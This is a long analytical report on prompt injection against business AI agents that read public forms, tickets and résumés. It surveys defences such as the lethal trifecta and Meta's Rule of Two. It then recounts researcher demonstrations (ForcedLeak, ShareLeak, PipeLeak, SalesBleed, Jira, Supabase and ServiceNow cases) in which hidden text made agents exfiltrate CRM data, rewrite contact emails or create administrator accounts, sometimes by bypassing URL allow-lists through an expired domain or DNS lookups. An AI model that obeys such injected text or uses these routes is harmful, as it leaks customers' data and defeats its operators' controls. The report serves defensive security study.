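# Business AI agents that read what the public submits: attack surface, incidents and liability in sales, support, hiring and insurance

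## How text from a public form reaches an AI agent

Businesses receive many sales enquiries, support requests, job applications and insurance claims from strangers, and they now use AI agents for some of the first reading. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as search customer records, send an email or reset a password. This creates a security problem because anyone can fill in a public form, and the agent that reads the entry may also be able to search the customer database.

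The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies from five countries, lists the parts of an AI agent as a model, tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. A person sets the agent's goals and "triggers", the conditions that start it working, and it can then run without continuous supervision. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a description that is hard to apply to work with customer records, job applications or insurance payments.

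Usually one business, the vendor, supplies the AI product, and another, the deployer, uses it to deal with its own customers, applicants or claimants. Much of the exposure depends on the deployer's choices, above all who may submit text and which tools the agent gets.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The sequence contains the deployer's standing instructions, the employee's question and whatever records the tools fetch, including the words a stranger typed into a form. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says all of this gets "glued together" before it reaches the model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by technical staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise says that current agent designs generally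 require trusted instructions and outside data to share one input.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database can never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token. Developers do train models to give the developers' instructions priority over anything in the data, and this helps. But David C thinks this training imposes a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, and that the problem may never be fully fixed.

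Prompt injection is text in an input that makes a language model depart from what its operator set it to do. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the agent, for instance by typing into a website's chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in a record or document that the agent reads later, often while working for someone else. The difference matters because an agent's access can depend on whom it is working for. A chat assistant that serves an anonymous visitor may have access to very little, while an agent that summarises records for a sales manager may have access to everything the manager can see. That agent may also read the record long after the attacker submitted it.

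Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the model provider's rules, such as those on dangerous chemistry. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the provider, but it puts the developers' own data at risk.

### Four ordinary submissions

An office manager needs forty chairs and fills in the enquiry form on a furniture maker's website. Each entry in this kind of form, called a lead form, becomes a record in the firm's customer relationship management (CRM) system, its database of customers, prospects and deals. The sender needs no account and can type any name and company. Salesforce, a large CRM vendor, says its lead form can generate up to 500 leads a day, with spam filtering, automatic assignment to staff and automatic email follow-up. When a salesperson asks the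 firm's AI agent to summarise the new leads, the agent reads the enquiry. The tools it uses to do this may also let it read other customers' accounts and deal sizes, update records or draft a reply. The office manager sees only the email that follows. Researchers showed that text arriving by this route could draw data out of Salesforce's own agents, as Poireault reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026), and Salesforce finished its fix that August.

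A request for help takes a different path. When a customer writes to a shop about a lamp that arrived with a cracked shade, the message becomes a ticket, a record in a helpdesk system. Zendesk, a helpdesk vendor, has a setting that lets a business accept tickets from anybody, without registration. Zendesk's *Can the help center remain publicly accessible* lists two narrower options, one for signed-in users whom the business has added and one that filters by email address. GitLab's *End users*, a page in the software company's public handbook, shows the open setting switched on.

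Open helpdesks do little to check a sender's identity. Zendesk warns in *How to effectively prevent and block spam tickets received from anonymous users* that a sender can put any email address on a ticket without proper verification. It has since added a check that suspends an anonymous web request until the sender confirms the address or a member of staff releases it, as described in *Creating and managing requests*. Zendesk made this the default from 7 May 2026, though a business can turn it off. The check doesn't cover tickets that arrive by ordinary email, as a product manager noted in Zendesk's *Verification for anonymous help center requests* (2026). Confirming an address also proves only that the sender can open that mailbox, not that they own the account in question.

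After the customer submits the lamp ticket, the agent may read it alongside help articles, order history and account details. It may be able to issue a refund or change an address. Unlike a sales agent, a support agent normally replies to whoever wrote in, so the customer sees its answer.

A bookkeeper applying for a job uploads a résumé to an applicant tracking system, software that stores job applications and helps to sort or rank them. Anyone can apply for a public vacancy, and employers commonly don't check identity until they are close to hiring, so at this stage the applicant's name is as unverified as the rest of the résumé. The agent compares the résumé with the job requirements and may have access to other applications. It often produces only a score, a summary or a place in a ranking, but some systems also send invitations or rejections. A recruiter sees the ranking, while the bookkeeper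 learns only whether they have an interview. David C uses this kind of system as a textbook example of indirect injection, in which the candidate hides text in the résumé and the model treats it as an instruction about how to judge the candidate.

People filing insurance claims usually have to submit more than people using sales, support or hiring forms. A driver with a dented door opens the insurer's app, gives a policy number, describes the accident and attaches photographs and a repair estimate. The insurer can first match the driver to a policy, but not every sender is a customer. The other party to a collision may also claim, and garages and doctors send in documents. An agent in claims handling may read the policy, past claims and the photographs. It may ask for more documents, estimate the damage, pass the file to a human adjuster with a recommendation or, where the insurer permits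 it, approve a small payment. The driver is then told the decision.

Submitted photographs can mislead an agent in two ways. A photograph can contain text that acts as a prompt injection, because a model that reads images also reads any text in them. A photograph can also be false, showing damage that never happened. This is fraud, and the model is still doing what its operator set it to do, but with bad evidence.

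None of these identity checks tests how the text affects the model. A customer with a confirmed address, a real applicant and a paid-up policyholder can each submit a prompt injection under their own name. The checks make senders easier to trace, which may deter some people, but the senders' text, files and images are still untrusted input because the business has not vetted the people submitting them.

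### What an attacker can gain

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent takes in untrusted input, has access to private data, and can send data out, whether through an email, a web request or a link that somebody clicks. A public form meets the first condition by design and a CRM meets the second, so whether data can be stolen often depends on the third. By Willison's account, vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the outward channel. This protects a single product, but a deployer who connects tools from several suppliers can bring together all three conditions even if no single supplier has done so.

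Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state (alter a record or a setting, for example) or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions before they take effect, or some other reliable check. Meta concedes that people sometimes confirm a warning without reading it.

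The words "change state" extend the rule to unauthorised actions, which can do harm without sending data out. If an agent can change the email address on an account or grant a refund, an attacker can profit from that change without extracting any data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this addition but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe", although it can do damage even when no private data is involved. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without that property could only change things that do not matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it leaves the deployer to decide which systems are sensitive.

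A corrupted judgement is harder to fit into either scheme. An attacker can get a résumé ranked higher, or a claim wrongly recommended for payment, without stealing data or using a forbidden tool. The agent does its ordinary job but reaches the wrong answer. Meta expressly excludes "lower consequence outcomes", such as misinformation in the agent's response, from its rule. That may be reasonable for an email assistant, but the purpose of a hiring or claims system is to produce that response.

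The usual safeguards are also weaker here. David C reports a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would stop theft from the furniture maker, because a stranger has no right to search the CRM. It does little for the recruiter, because a résumé is supposed to influence its own score. Human approval is also less effective when the person approving sees a ranking and never opens the document behind it.

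### Injection and the missing permission check

Some attacks on AI agents use prompt injection, while others succeed because ordinary software doesn't check whether the person making a request is entitled to make it. The US non-profit MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, has separate entries for the two. Under *CWE-862*, "missing authorization", a product performs no authorization check when someone tries to reach a resource or perform an action. MITRE's example is a message board that makes users log in but then shows them any message whose number they supply, including other people's private mail. The fix is to check that the logged-in user is the message's addressee. Under *CWE-1427*, which covers prompt injection, a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to confuse a user's input with the developer's instructions.

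A rough test is to imagine replacing the agent with a plain web form. If the same request would still succeed, the fault is a missing check. By that test, the Instagram account takeovers of 2026 came from a missing check, as in the message board case. Meta stated in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that its AI support tool "functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to check whether the email address in a password-reset request matched the account's.

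The remedies also differ. A programmer can permanently fix a missing check with a few lines of code. For prompt injection, MITRE recommends sanitising the input and rates that remedy highly effective, but David C warns that an attacker can rephrase a blocked message in endless ways. MITRE's example helps explain the conflict, because its program takes a catalogue number and can reject anything that does not look like one. A cover letter or an account of a car accident has no fixed format to check against.

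The two faults often occur in the same system. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone with few rights manipulates into using its greater ones. The six agencies describe a hypothetical support agent that receives broad access at start-up and then relies on stored permission decisions. An intruder who compromises a scheduling add-on can call account functions that should need fresh verification each time, and can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request would contain that attack, but not always an indirect injection. An agent working for a sales manager searches with the manager's rights, so the searches pass every check even when injected text prompts them.

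### What each kind of evidence can show

A demonstration is an attack that researchers show in a test or authorised setting, with no known victim. It proves that the attack worked on the day of the test, but not that any criminal has used it. Demonstrations also go out of date quickly. In June 2025 Willison listed more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had found this kind of data theft, and vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them. Reports often include a CVSS score, a standard rating from 0 to 10 of how severe a software flaw is, which doesn't measure how many victims the flaw has had.

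An attack counts as confirmed if a real intruder carried it out and either the victim acknowledges it or good evidence establishes it. Confirmed attacks are the best proof that somebody found the effort worthwhile, though the details tend to come from the victim's lawyers. In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta counted 37 users in that state, which it calls an upper bound because some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. A short list of confirmed attacks doesn't show that attacks are rare. An agent's improper actions can leave log entries that look legitimate, as the six agencies warn, and an employer who interviews the wrong candidate may never learn why.

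Counts of what is present on live systems depend heavily on what researchers can see from outside. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) identified 10,417 websites with AI chatbot plugins by looking for traces in the pages' code. They checked 200 sites by hand and found a working chatbot on 125. They left out enterprise products such as Zendesk, so their results provide little evidence about the helpdesks of large firms.

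Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, but the success rates they report apply only to the model tested and the effort put into the attack. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate set of five tasks, allowing 25 attempts at each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is two years old, so the figures are dated. The effect of effort is more likely to have lasted, and a public form makes repeated attempts very easy.

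Surveys capture only what people are willing to report, and respondents may not know what their firm's software does. Fraud statistics are also incomplete, because an insurer can count only the fraud it has caught or suspects. Legal records show who has had to answer for an agent's output, which no technical test can establish. But these records differ greatly in weight, because a complaint contains allegations, a settlement usually leaves the facts undecided, and a ruling binds only within its own jurisdiction.

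## Researchers' demonstrations on sales and CRM systems

Between July 2025 and September 2026, three security firms published six demonstrations in which text from a stranger made a business's AI agent disclose or alter customer records. The text arrived through a public Salesforce form in four demonstrations, a Microsoft form in one and email in one. In each case, the firm told the vendor before publishing.

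### A customer service agent that read its own email

Microsoft has showcased a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for businesses to build their own agents. Researchers at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, made a simplified copy and attacked it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the agent watched an inbox, looked up the customer and forwarded each request to the right representative. The agent used a file of account owners and, in the copy, a connection to a Salesforce CRM.

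The researchers attacked the agent by email, first getting it to reveal the names of its files and tools. A later email made it reply with the entire account-owner file, and another made it reply with dozens of full CRM records, as many as fit in one message. No employee took any action. The file in the copy had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time.

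Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft reproduced it in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw "critical" and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity thinks, based on its own tests, that the fix is mainly a classifier that tries to recognise prompt injections and stop them before they reach the agent. The original emails no longer work, but Zenity expects reworded ones to get through.

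Zenity also advises deployers to list the exact addresses whose emails may start the agent, which would have stopped this attack. This works well for an internal agent but is much less useful in customer service, where the agent has to answer people whose addresses the business has never seen.

Zenity's copy of McKinsey's agent leaked data on Microsoft's real platform, but McKinsey's own agent may have had protections that the copy lacked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), by a practitioner who admits to being suspicious of security researchers' reports, noted that Zenity had used a copy but still called the findings sobering.

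Zenity presented the work that August at the security conference Black Hat, in a talk that also covered ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and other products, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, wrote in *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), on the blog mbgsec, that the team had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* turned this count into a warning that over 3,500 agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks. Bargury's post supports a weaker claim, because it doesn't state how many of the agents had access to a CRM or would have leaked anything. The count does suggest that an attacker could easily find agents to try.

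The same talk included an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, that altered records instead of sending data out. The researchers submitted support cases through a public web form of a kind they had found on hundreds of sites. When a sales representative asked Einstein about open cases, the assistant changed the email address on every contact record to one the attacker had chosen. The firm's messages to its customers would then have gone to the attacker's server. The attack worked only where the deployer had switched on an action from Salesforce's ready-made library. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, declined to give a date for a fix, and closed the report. More than 90 days had passed by the time Bargury published.

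### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with CRM data. In June 2025, Adir Gruss of the security firm Aim told Fortune (2025) that Agentforce might have the same weakness that Aim had found in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and called EchoLeak. Another firm, Noma Security, reported a similar flaw in Agentforce on 28 July and published it in September as ForcedLeak.

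Noma hid instructions in the description field of the Salesforce lead form. The attack then required an employee to ask Agentforce to process the new leads, which is a routine request. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agent followed both the employee's request and the hidden instructions, searched the CRM for lead data and sent it to an outside server inside a request for an image. Salesforce restricted the domains that such requests could reach, but one domain on its approved list had expired and was on sale for about $5. The theft was also hard to notice because the data went to an address that Salesforce trusted (SecurityWeek, *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*).

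Any organisation that used Agentforce with the lead form switched on was exposed. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the flaw's CVSS score was 9.1 at first and later 9.4.

Salesforce took back the expired domain. From 8 September 2025 it also enforced a control called Trusted URLs, which lets Agentforce and Einstein agents send output only to web addresses on an approved list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk breaking something. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described the control as a defence against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", which implies that it expected some injections to succeed.

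This approach is sensible, and PromptArmor, a security firm, has written favourably about it, but it depends on what administrators put on the list. PromptArmor warns them against broad entries that admit any site where strangers can post material, and recommends blocking images from listed domains unless the business needs them. It also recommends a setting that replaces sensitive data, such as phone numbers, with placeholders before the text reaches the model. The agent then can't leak that data by any route, but it can't use it for its own work either.

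Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the documentation for a newer product, states that the product removes web addresses from its output by default. To pull in material from a service such as Google Drive, administrators have to list that service as trusted, so the list tends to grow as they connect more useful services.

Itay Ravia, head of Aim's research group, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that more such flaws would turn up in popular agents. Two more had turned up in Agentforce by the following September.

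### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

In April 2026 Capsule Security, another firm in the same business, published two flaws together, one in Copilot Studio and one in Agentforce.

The Microsoft flaw, ShareLeak, could be exploited through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for shared sites and documents. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text that an outsider typed into the form could trigger the agent's connected actions and send customer data to an email address the attacker controlled, without any employee doing anything.

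Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, a secondary account that draws on the news site VentureBeat. A week later, according to MITRE's record, Microsoft gave it a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, under the title *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Capsule called this "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. A CVE number is useful to deployers because their security teams follow the catalogue and may otherwise never hear of a flaw that a vendor repairs on its own servers. Microsoft repaired ShareLeak internally and told customers they needed to do nothing, according to a CSO Online article copied on longform.social, and customers were left with little idea of what had changed.

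Like ForcedLeak, PipeLeak, the Salesforce flaw, started from the lead form and required an employee to ask the agent to review the lead. The agent then fetched lead records from the CRM and emailed them out. Capsule's researchers extracted many leads from a single form entry and found no cap on the volume. The new Trusted URLs control would have helped little, because it governs web addresses and the data left in an email the agent had permission to send.

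Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but held that the leak depended on how a customer had configured the agent, and it pointed customers to human approval of the agent's actions. A person who has to confirm each outgoing email has a fair chance of stopping one that is addressed to a stranger and full of other companies' details. Claw Times reports that Salesforce "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human approval the default for emails that agents send. When Capsule published, Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory.

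Critics replied that an agent that has to wait for a person isn't very autonomous, according to TechTarget's summary of a Dark Reading article. That is true, but it is an objection to the product's advertising more than to the fix. Capsule itself recommended manual oversight, along with stricter cleaning of inputs. The default setting is a better reason to criticize Salesforce's response. If the company had to change the default to make agents ask before sending email, customers who had left the setting alone were presumably exposed, and it seems harsh to blame that on their configuration.

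### SalesBleed

Zenity's researchers returned to the lead form in 2026. They reported a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed to Salesforce in June. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. Poireault gives no severity score for SalesBleed.

Again, an outsider submitted a lead and an Agentforce agent read it during normal work. The agent then queried the CRM and passed on company names, deal sizes and other fields. Less than a year earlier, Salesforce had introduced a control called Trusted URLs in response to ForcedLeak. The researchers got past it by sending the data out in the address lookups that computers make before they connect to a site.

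The researchers chose to request only company names and deal sizes. Zenity says the instructions could have requested anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts. A list of open deals would be valuable to a competitor, and a fraudster could use contact details to write convincingly to a firm's customers.

Poireault describes SalesBleed as "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to click anything. The label needs some care, because Bargury also applies it to the Einstein attack, which began only when a sales representative asked about open cases. In that usage it means that no employee has to make a mistake. An incoming email was enough to start the Copilot Studio agent, without any employee. For a deployer, this difference affects when a leak happens more than how dangerous it is. An agent that starts by itself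 can leak data within seconds of a submission, at any hour, while one that waits for a question will leak it when somebody reviews the leads, presumably quite soon in a sales department.

### Whether the fixes closed the way in or the way out

| Demonstration | Way in | Employee's part | Way out, or effect | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agent (Zenity) | Email to an inbox | None | Email reply | A filter on incoming text, as far as Zenity could tell |
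| Einstein (Zenity) | Public support-case form | Asks about open cases | Altered contact addresses | Work on a fix, with no date given |
| ForcedLeak (Noma) | Lead form | Asks the agent to process leads | Image request to an expired trusted domain | Domain recovered; output limited to trusted addresses |
| ShareLeak (Capsule) | SharePoint form | None | Email | Internal repair |
| PipeLeak (Capsule) | Lead form | Asks the agent to review a lead | Email | Human approval by default for agent emails, reportedly |
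| SalesBleed (Zenity) | Lead form | No click needed | Address lookups | Gap in the control on web addresses closed |

Three firms demonstrated attacks through Salesforce's lead form and published them within twelve months of each other. According to the available accounts, Salesforce responded each time by closing the route through which data could leave. It first blocked unapproved web addresses, then required human review of outgoing email, then fixed a gap in the web address control. Agents still read text that strangers submit through the form.

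Salesforce seems to have had little choice. A lead form is of little use if it can't accept free text from strangers, so the company could at most have filtered what they submitted. Microsoft appears to have chosen a filter in April 2025. Seven months later, Capsule reported ShareLeak in the same Microsoft product. This is consistent with Zenity's prediction that injections would continue to get through, but ShareLeak used a different entry point, and nobody has said publicly whether its text passed the same filter.

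On mbgsec, Bargury calls filters and model training "soft boundaries", which work most of the time. "Hard boundaries" are enforced by ordinary software regardless of what the model produces, such as a rule that an agent may contact only listed domains. People can get past hard boundaries only through bugs, which programmers can fix, whereas Bargury expects that some wording will always defeat a soft boundary. On this view, Salesforce is right to work on hard boundaries, and the expired domain and the address lookups were flaws in a worthwhile defence.

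It is difficult to block every route by which data can leave an agent because there are so many. The six demonstrations used web links, images, email and address lookups, and a deployer who connects an agent to a messaging service or a shared drive adds another. Some attacks don't need to send data out. The Einstein attack changed records inside the CRM, so restricting outgoing web addresses would not have prevented the damage.

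Bargury's own example shows that even a hard boundary can be fragile. In a July 2025 blog post, he praised Einstein for showing CRM search results in a fixed panel without feeding them back to the model, so that instructions hidden in a record could not take effect "until someone finds a bypass". Less than three weeks later, Zenity presented an attack on Einstein that started from text in CRM cases.

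None of the reported fixes reduced what the agent could read, and this may be where a deployer has most to gain. An agent that summarises today's enquiries needs those enquiries and perhaps the senders' earlier ones, but not every deal in the company. If its search tool could return only those records, the same injection, sending data out by the same route, would have exposed only a handful of leads. A cap on the number of records per request would also help, as Capsule's bulk extraction suggests. These limits would make the agent less useful, because salespeople also like to ask which past customers resemble a new one. Willison's three conditions for data theft allow for restricting what the agent can read as well as blocking the route out, but the deployer has to apply that restriction, since a vendor can't ship it as a patch.

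Researchers who want attention have good reason to start with Salesforce, because it is a large vendor with a standard public form. The three findings therefore don't show that Salesforce is less secure than other CRM vendors.

### How much weight the demonstrations can bear

All three finders sell protection for AI agents. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform when it announced ForcedLeak, according to SecurityWeek. Commercial interest probably explains some of the catchy names and excited language, but it is a poor reason to doubt that the attacks worked, given how the vendors responded. Microsoft reproduced the Copilot Studio attack and paid for the report. It also entered ShareLeak in the CVE catalogue under its own authority. Salesforce changed its products after each of the three lead form reports.

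The researchers' own interest may well have shaped their choice of set-up. They prepared the environments, and in the Copilot Studio case they also decided what the agent could access. Zenity's write-up shows the emails that worked but not how many failed first. A real attacker would know less about the target, although Zenity's agent disclosed its files and tools when asked.

Severity scores are a weak guide to the differences between these flaws. ShareLeak scored 7.5 and ForcedLeak 9.4, yet ForcedLeak needed an employee's help and ShareLeak did not. EchoLeak, which closely resembles both, scored 9.3. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives the ratings behind ShareLeak's score: an attacker needs no account, no special conditions and no action by a user, and the harm is a serious loss of confidentiality, with no effect on integrity or availability. In the scoring formula, ease of attack contributes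 about 3.9 points, the maximum, and the loss of confidentiality about 3.6, for a total of 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. The formula does not account for how many records the agent is connected to, which a deployer would most like to know.

No victim of any of these flaws is publicly known. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, comes closest to claiming otherwise, treating ShareLeak and PipeLeak as flaws exploited in practice. But the entry is AI-generated, carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, and names nobody who lost data. It seems to describe Capsule's tests as attacks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces an assessment of ShareLeak by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which lists exploitation as "none". It also reports an EPSS score of 0.13%, a standard estimate of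 the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. CISA's rating may predate Capsule's publication, so it is better evidence about the months when few people knew of the flaw than about the period afterwards.

Criminal groups have stolen large amounts of CRM data, but none of these accounts links such a theft to the six demonstrations. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring because attacks like these are hard to notice.

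Lead form attacks leave a trace because the malicious text stays in the CRM as a lead record until somebody deletes it. After ForcedLeak, The Hacker News passed on advice that businesses should search their existing leads for entries containing unusual instructions. A business that ran Agentforce on its lead form before September 2025 can still do this if it has kept the old leads.

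## Researchers' tests of helpdesks, chat assistants and a hiring portal

Salespeople mostly want an agent to read and summarise, but customers who write to a helpdesk usually want something done, such as a password reset or a refund. Businesses therefore give support agents tools that alter accounts, and then have to establish who sent each message.

An anonymous visitor should get public information and little else. A logged-in customer should get their own records, and ordinary software can enforce this by limiting each search to that customer's account. Impostors are a harder problem, because once a system accepts a false identity, every later permission check passes. An agent that helps support staff with a ticket adds a further complication, because it usually has an employee's access.

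### Tickets that staff opened

In June 2025, researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, published an attack on Jira Service Management, a helpdesk product from Atlassian. A month earlier, Atlassian had released a server that let outside AI models work with Jira through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) describe posing as an outside customer and submitting a ticket that contained instructions for a model. A support engineer then processed the ticket with Anthropic's Claude. Claude had the engineer's permissions, so it could fetch internal data that the customer had no right to see. It wrote that data into the ticket, where the customer could read it.

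The attacks on Salesforce needed a route for sending data out, such as a link or an email. A helpdesk ticket already provides one, because customers and staff both read it. Salesforce relied on limits on outside web addresses, which would not have stopped data from leaving through a ticket.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attacker as an anonymous external user, but a stranger can submit a ticket only if the business has set up its portal to allow it. Cato's researchers found many ticket portals with an ordinary web search. Like Zenity's count of Copilot Studio agents, the search doesn't show how many were exposed. The researchers also described, but didn't carry out, a longer attack in which a criminal takes over a business partner's email account and uses a ticket to spread a malicious link among the firm's staff.

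Atlassian doesn't seem to have answered Cato publicly. In an undated note to customers, it calls the use of MCP with its products "a customer-elected action" and warns that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". It advises customers to give an agent as little access as possible and to require human approval for any action that changes data. Restricting access would have limited Cato's attack. Human approval is less sure to help, because an engineer who replies to tickets all day might well approve one more reply. Cato recommends a rule that blocks agents from creating or editing records, or at least raises an alert when they try, and sells a product that can enforce it. A strict block would also prevent the agent from answering customers.

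A later finding fits less well with the phrase "customer-elected". In August 2026 PromptArmor showed that an injection could make Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, send Jira data to an attacker's website. The attack worked even where the organisation had switched off Rovo's web search, because that setting did not disable the tool that opens web pages. A user who reopened the chat afterwards would have seen no sign of the theft.

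Support tickets can also reach AI agents outside the helpdesk. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket in Jira could mislead Cursor, an AI coding agent, according to Snyk (2025). This put a developer at risk, and developers may have access to passwords and source code that support engineers don't need.

In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis showed that Supabase, a database service popular with app developers, could also be attacked through a developer using Cursor. When the developer asked Cursor's agent to read recent support tickets, the agent could follow instructions hidden in one of them. mcp.directory, a guide to MCP products, reports that the agent then queried a table of sensitive tokens. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that the agent could copy private data into a text field the attacker could see.

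In this case the agent had more than an employee's ordinary permissions. Supabase databases can use row-level security, a set of rules that limits each user to certain rows of a table, but the agent used a special credential exempt from those rules. Supabase objected to the suggestion that MCP "bypasses" row-level security and said that the rules stay fully enforced, but it conceded that the agent had operated at a higher privilege. Both statements can be true, but the rules don't protect customers' data from an agent that is exempt from them.

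In the same answer, Supabase said it knew of no customer who had lost data this way, but admitted that its safeguards had reduced the risk without removing it. These included wrapping the results of each database query in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data. Supabase had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. It now tells developers never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live database that real customers use.

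That advice suits someone building an app, but a helpdesk can't follow it because its agent has to handle real customers' tickets. Two of Supabase's other suggestions suit a helpdesk better. The first is a read-only mode, which would have stopped this attack because the agent had to write the stolen data back into the database. Supabase warns, however, that a read-only agent can still expose data to whoever sees its answers. The second is a design called CaMeL, which separates the model that handles untrusted text from the model that controls the tools.

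### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells helpdesk and workflow software to large organisations. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the firm AppOmni, tested whether an attacker could use one of ServiceNow's AI agents to reach another. Costello set up agents that only an administrator could use and created a low-ranking user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. The user then submitted a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When the administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own.

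By default, ServiceNow's agents have the permissions of the person who started the conversation, here the administrator, not those of the person who wrote the text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make an ordinary user an administrator and to send data out by email.

ServiceNow replied that its agents were working as intended, and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the result of default settings. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically join one team, and each can find and call on the others. AppOmni says many users don't realise this. It also says such attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without human approval. A deployer can therefore stop them by requiring approval for tools that change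 records or send email, and can limit the damage by putting powerful agents in a separate team.

The attacker in this test needed an account, so they were more like a junior employee or a registered customer than a stranger. AppOmni also had a commercial interest, since it launched a product to monitor ServiceNow's agents on 19 November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025), the same month that the finding made the news.

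Costello's second finding, BodySnatcher, could be exploited without an account. AppOmni reported it to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The flaw became public in January 2026.

ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. These connections used the same secret credential for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. Anyone who had the credential and knew an administrator's email address could give orders in that administrator's name. In the test, Costello had an agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent followed a plain instruction that the system had attributed to the wrong person, so the attack didn't involve prompt injection.

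ServiceNow had set the agent's record-creating tool to require human approval, and the agent asked for confirmation before each change. But it asked the person who had made the request, so the attacker was able to approve the change under the same false name. Better-worded warnings can't fix this weakness. Human approval protects an account only if the person approving is someone other than the person asking, or has at least proved who they are.

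AppOmni considers the identity flaws relatively minor on their own. Without the agent, an attacker could have sent a message to support staff in a colleague's name but not seen the reply. The agent made the flaws more serious because it could create records in any table, including the one that lists administrators. ServiceNow had shipped this agent to every customer as an example.

ServiceNow changed the credentials, removed the example agent, updated the systems it hosts and emailed its customers. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists ServiceNow's severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers, according to Red Hot Cyber. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to that time, though nobody can really check that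 ranking. It has a stronger basis for recommending that businesses require a second proof of identity, such as a code from an authenticator app, before linking an outside conversation to an account.

### Chat assistants open to customers

An attacker who submits a helpdesk ticket has to wait for an employee to get to it, while a chat assistant on a public website answers the attacker directly. What the attacker gains from a chat assistant depends heavily on what it can access, and the train operator Eurostar's chatbot could access almost nothing.

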